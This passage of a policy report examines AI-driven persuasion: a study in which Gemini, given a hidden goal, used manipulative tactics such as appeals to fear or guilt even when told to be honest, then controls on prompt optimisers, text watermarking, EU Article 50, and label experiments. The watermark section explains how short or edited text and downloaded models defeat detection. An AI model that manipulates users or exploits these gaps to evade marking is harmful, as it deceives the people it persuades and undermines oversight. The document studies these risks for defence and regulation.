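Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read a set of one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The prompt for half of these conversations included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The prompt for the others contained only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

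A judge model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies with the manipulative prompt and 8.8% with the goal-only prompt. An instruction to be honest therefore didn't eliminate manipulation, although some tactics, such as appeals to guilt, don't require a false statement.

The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds and whether they acted on their opinions. Depending on the topic, participants could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.)

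| Topic | Where both prompts beat the cards | Difference between the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening views, reversing views, signing a petition | None significant |
| Finance | Strengthening views, reversing views, investing a bonus | Manipulative prompt better at strengthening views |
| Health | Nowhere | Manipulative prompt better at reversing views |

On health, the goal-only prompt strengthened people's views even less than the cards did. The health cards contained supposed focus-group reviews, which may have been unusually convincing.

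On public policy, the manipulative prompt produced more than three times as many manipulative replies, with no significant gain in persuasion. People tended to move less towards Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have tried fear or guilt more often on people who were already resisting. Still, they suggest that an optimiser that scores prompts on persuasion wouldn't necessarily favour every manipulative tactic.

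Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems fairly harmless in one country could be more effective in another.

A company could run a prompt optimiser on its own model before release and test the winning prompt on people. Akbulut and colleagues didn't search for the best prompt, so their study may understate what a determined user could achieve. They also didn't test Gemini as a tool for writing campaign material, which is the more common worry about prompt optimisers. A simulated audience would make the optimiser's search cheaper, but the final test would still need real participants, because Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

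### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The study by Akbulut and colleagues expands on the tests in Google's framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and GPT-4o received a "medium" rating for it in 2024. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't set a threshold for persuasion either.

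OpenAI's decision is defensible because the harm from persuasive text depends heavily on who publishes it and how many people see it, and a test before release can't measure either. Investigations can, and they have exposed real campaigns, but they begin only after somebody has misused the model. A tracked category commits the company to testing each major model before release, which also lets outsiders see whether the risk is growing.

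OpenAI still has obligations in Europe despite the decision. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess.

Safety frameworks mostly cover severe, large-scale harm. Even a strict one would do little about a shop whose optimised prompt produces exaggerated claims about how fast a kettle boils. Preventing that depends on controls in the optimiser or in the service that runs the model.

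### Four points of control

A company could check the task a user states, the score, the finished prompt, or the pattern of use across an account.

The stated task is the easiest place to catch someone who openly asks for fake testimonials or a network of false identities. Companies already train their models to refuse such requests, but this doesn't catch someone who describes propaganda as ordinary marketing.

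A strict filter would also catch people who study deception or try to counter it. Kronfeld and colleagues had a model imitate pro-Russian accounts, and Akbulut and colleagues told one to manipulate people. Without context, both requests look more harmful than a propagandist's request for "engaging posts".

The score can reveal more about what prompts are being optimised to do than the task description can, because it determines which prompts the optimiser keeps. An optimiser could detect when a score rewards sales or changes of opinion without checking for truth, then warn the user or add a penalty for false claims by default.

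That is a proposal. Google offers a groundedness score, but using it is optional, and none of the company reports on influence operations described above mentions screening customers' scores. Blocking every persuasion score would affect most advertisers, along with charities and public health campaigns. A default that users can change would be better. It wouldn't stop a propagandist, but it would help a business that doesn't want to publish false claims.

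A model company often can't see the score used to optimise a prompt. If the score comes from people's choices between outputs, as in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, the company receives the requests for text, but whoever is optimising the prompt doesn't have to send it the choices.

A person or a judge model can review an optimised prompt before anyone uses it. This would catch explicit instructions to manipulate, like those in Google DeepMind's study. It could easily miss a prompt that states only a goal, which Akbulut and colleagues say may appear innocuous, so a company would also need to check a sample of outputs. The review might wrongly flag prompts from novelists writing a con artist's dialogue or banks training their staff to recognise fraud.

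Anthropic said in August 2025 that it uses automated classifiers to detect policy violations as people use its models. These classifiers check usage in general and do not specifically review optimised prompts.

Toolmakers could make prompts easier to check by building on aPSF. It keeps each part of the prompt separate and changes only one at a time, so a toolmaker could put the honesty instructions in their own part and lock it. In tests by Liu and colleagues on four sets of reasoning questions, locking the other parts during each change didn't reduce average accuracy, which was 79.1% with locking and 78.1% without it. However, those locks were temporary, and a permanently locked honesty instruction could still lower a prompt's persuasion score.

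Liu and colleagues also removed parts of a prompt one at a time to see how much each contributed. Removing the part about understanding the problem lowered accuracy on difficult maths questions by 2.1 points. The same test could show which part of an advertising prompt leads to false claims. They didn't try either idea on persuasive text.

Model companies can look for patterns across many requests, because some misuse isn't visible in any single one. One political post looks harmless, but hundreds in different voices from the same account may not. Anthropic said in 2025 that it summarises activity across conversations to find this kind of misuse, and gave automated influence operations as an example.

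A prompt search also has a recognisable pattern, but so does much legitimate testing. In one GRACE search, on sorting questions by topic, the program made about 14,400 calls to the target model and 80 to the optimiser model, which wrote the prompts. If different companies supplied the two models, the optimiser's supplier would see only the 80 calls.

Even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers, because they far outnumber influence operations. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 accounts run prompt searches and 100 of them belong to influence operations. A detector that catches 90% of those 100 accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 guilty accounts and 999 innocent ones, so only about one in 12 flagged accounts would be guilty. The company could use the flags to decide which accounts its investigators review, but banning people automatically would be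 unfair.

### What a provider can't see

None of these controls applies when someone runs the search on their own computer with a downloaded model. They don't lose much quality by doing so, at least in maths. When aPSF optimised prompts for a small Qwen model, that model averaged 81.65% on four sets of maths problems with prompts written by Qwen3-8B, and 82.32% with prompts written by gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger. The gap was wider for a small Llama model, which averaged 72.86% with Qwen3-8B's prompts and 74.90% with gpt-oss-120b's.

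The searcher can then use the finished prompt on a commercial service. But persuasion prompts may transfer poorly between models, so getting the best results from a commercial model may require at least some testing on it, which would give the provider a chance to notice the search.

The provider can also examine the finished prompt and the text it produces while the customer uses the service. If the customer writes the final text with a downloaded model too, the provider has no record of any of it. The platforms and publications that carry the text must then catch the deception.

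## Do labels and disclosure rules help?

Labels can show readers and platforms that a model wrote a text, but the most direct experiment found no sign that they make political messages less persuasive. They also depend on somebody applying them, which an honest business may well do but a propagandist has good reason to avoid.

The law uses two kinds of label. The first, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls disclosure, is a notice that people can read, such as "written with AI" at the top of an article. The second is a mark that software can detect but readers normally can't see. The publisher adds the notice, while the company that runs the model adds the mark, so the mark can survive even if the publisher wants to hide where the text came from.

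### Why is text harder to mark than images?

An image can carry both metadata and a watermark. The metadata is a record of the image's origin stored in the file, with a digital signature to expose tampering. The watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, calls for companies to use both for images, audio and video.

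Plain text can't carry metadata, because copying a paragraph copies only its words. The remaining option is a watermark in the wording. According to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code*, the EU code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), but says it may be less reliable near that length than in longer passages. Many slogans, product descriptions and social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens. An early draft of the code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), said that marking very short texts would reduce their quality.

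A text watermark works by slightly favouring some tokens (words or parts of words) over others. A chat model writes one token at a time and often has several reasonable choices. In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of the possible tokens as favoured at each step, and the model picks a favoured one a little more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens, while watermarked text might, for illustration, contain 60%. A program with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate how likely an excess that large would be by chance.

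In an unwatermarked text of n tokens, the share of tokens the watermark favours has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At 200 tokens that is 3.5 percentage points, so an excess of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors. Roughly one in 400 human-written texts would reach that by chance, so a platform that checked a million of them would wrongly flag more than 2,000. A threshold of four standard errors would cut the false alarms to about 30, but a typical watermarked text would need 400 tokens to reach it.

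Editing dilutes the pattern. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens with ordinary ones, the excess falls to 7.5 points and it takes about 710 tokens to reach the same threshold. If the editor replaces half, it takes 1,600. Real watermarks are more sophisticated than this, but they weaken in short or edited text for the same reason. They are also hard to embed in names, prices and specifications, where the model has hardly any choice of words. Photographs are easier to watermark because they have millions of pixels, and nobody notices a tiny change to any of them.

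Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Anthropic chose a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which it will add to future Claude models first and earlier ones later. Companies that sign the EU's AI transparency code must also let the public check content for their marks, usually for free. Anyone who doesn't know which model wrote an article currently has to try each company's detector in turn. *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, says signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for instance by adding a public signal that points to the right detector.

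Detectors for unmarked AI text remain optional. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the code treats them as too immature to meet the law's standards.

### What does EU law require?

The main rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It divides duties between *providers*, the companies that offer an AI system, and *deployers*, the organisations and professionals who use one. The table shows the four duties most relevant to persuasion, with dates from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

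| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

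All four therefore apply now. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment, set the December date by giving companies four extra months to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the duties mean. The guidelines exempt grammar corrections and translations from marking, so a false article that a person wrote in Russian and a model translated into fluent English would not need a mark. It would need one if a model rewrote it in a way that changed its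 style and structure.

The labelling duty for text covers politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and other subjects of public debate. It does not cover ordinary advertisements and product descriptions, but it may apply if they make claims about health, safety or sustainability. The kettle shop could publish "Boils in under a minute" without an AI label, but might need one if it described the kettle as "eco-friendly".

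A publisher can leave out the label if two conditions hold. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must have had control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines treat fact-checking as the minimum, so correcting the spelling or having a second model do the review isn't enough. They also say the publisher should make the responsible person's or organisation's contact details easy to find. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

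This suits newspapers, whose editors already check articles and answer for mistakes. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. But it also means that readers can't assume a person wrote an article just because it has no label.

Marking has a larger gap, because somebody running a downloaded model may produce text with no mark at all. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Many of the researchers in the earlier experiments used downloadable models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and neither company is on the published list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but Article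 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to models themselves. The Commission only encourages companies that release a model on its own to build in a watermark.

### How do China and New York compare?

China involves platforms more directly. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, generally require both a visible notice and metadata, whether or not the subject is of public interest. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell readers if they find it. If there is no metadata but the user declares that AI made the post, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated. The EU's Article 50 does not require platforms to act on the marks, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve them.

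A Chinese user can ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a log for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a campaign. However, the metadata is no more likely to survive copy and paste than metadata used in other countries.

New York's law is much narrower. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) explains that advertisers must conspicuously disclose certain digitally created human figures, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers figures that seem to give a visual or audiovisual performance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), so a text-only advertisement appears to fall outside it.

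New York's disclosure duty depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone (Croke Fairchild, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). So an honest kettle advertisement with an AI actor needs a notice, but a false written description of the same kettle doesn't, although consumer law forbids the false claim. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, New York is the only state with such a law so far, and a similar bill is pending in California.

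### Do labels make text less persuasive?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels make messages less persuasive, using a sample of 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and then rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote the messages, following hand-written instructions to use evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They chose four policies on which few people have firm opinions, such as letting colleges pay student athletes.

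Participants who read about the same policy all saw the same message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
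| AI label instead of human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it, even though people noticed the labels. In the group with the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

The study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. At the lower end of the first interval, an AI label would remove about 18% of the persuasion (1.73 of 9.74 points). The best hand-written prompt in the British experiments increased persuasion by 27%. If both figures applied to the same message, the prompt would slightly more than offset the label's effect.

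The label's wording may have favoured the messages labelled as AI, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated". The messages were also accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people reject a false one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more for text that relies on personal stories, because readers can judge evidence without knowing who presented it. Of the five participant characteristics they tested, only age made a difference, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

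Other experiments have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the human was described as an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A third, however, found that people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In a fourth, which matched messages to readers' personalities, disclosing the use of AI made little difference.

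The two unfavourable results compare an AI label with a human one. Under a law that labels only AI text, the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label, and Gallegos and colleagues found almost no difference between those. Their data are more than two years old, though, and people's attitudes to AI text may have changed as they have seen more of it.

### What else can labels do?

A reader may want to know that a model wrote an article even if the label doesn't change their opinion. They might check a surprising figure or read something else instead. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge this use of labels but didn't test it.

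Marks can also help authorities enforce the labelling rule. If a website publishes an unlabelled article about an election and a detector finds a watermark, the authority can ask the publisher for evidence that somebody reviewed the article. The watermark doesn't show that the article is false. A label also doesn't make illegal content legal, as the European Commission stresses, so marking a deceptive advertisement "AI-generated" doesn't excuse the deception.

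Platforms could use watermarks to investigate networks of fake accounts, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including from disinformation. A single 40-token post is far too short to test for a watermark. But if an operator asks a model for 50 posts at once, as the Kenyan operator did, the batch is about 2,000 tokens long and probably counts as one long text that needs a watermark. A platform that reassembled the batch would have five times as many tokens as the simplified detector above needed.

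The platform would first need some other reason to group those accounts, such as shared login details. Even then, the same watermark in all their posts would be weak evidence of coordination, because millions of innocent people use the same models. The Commission's guidelines also say that companies shouldn't process information about a text's creator for the purpose of marking it, so the mark can't connect the posts to one customer. The model company might be able to do that from its account records.

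### One article under the rules

Suppose a political consultancy in the EU wants to discredit a proposed energy law. It uses a prompt optimiser to find the prompt that scores highest for persuasion, then has a commercial chat model write an 800-word article from that prompt. An employee tidies a few sentences, and the consultancy posts the article on its website under the name of an invented energy analyst. The article contains two false figures and has no AI label.

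The marking duty applies when the model writes the article. The article is about 1,070 tokens, long enough for a watermark to survive light editing. If the consultancy had used a downloaded model that didn't watermark its output, a watermark detector could not have identified the text as AI-generated.

A consultancy that publishes an AI-written article on a matter of public interest must label it under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A consultancy that only tidies a few sentences and credits an invented analyst doesn't qualify, because it hasn't reviewed the substance and the analyst can't take legal responsibility. Leaving out the label therefore breaches Article 50.

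Article 50 doesn't prohibit the false name or the false figures. The consultancy could have used the invented byline without an AI label if a real editor had checked the facts and the consultancy had openly taken responsibility as publisher. An editor who knowingly approved the false figures wouldn't have done a genuine fact-check, but the authority would have to prove that. The consultancy might also place the article in a real newspaper, as the Iranian operation did with its fake journalists, and the newspaper's editing could then satisfy the exception.

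The duty to label the article also depends on who posts it. A private individual posting it as a hobby would have no such duty. A consultancy outside the EU would have to label it if it intended people in the EU to read it, but the authorities would have to find out who was behind the false name before they could fine anyone.

None of these rules covers the search for the prompt. The guidelines exclude output that passes only between machines, so they probably exclude the candidate prompts and any trial articles that only a judge model reads. The published article doesn't reveal the search either, because it would carry the same kind of watermark if the consultancy had typed a one-line request, and nobody could recover the score or the rejected drafts from it.
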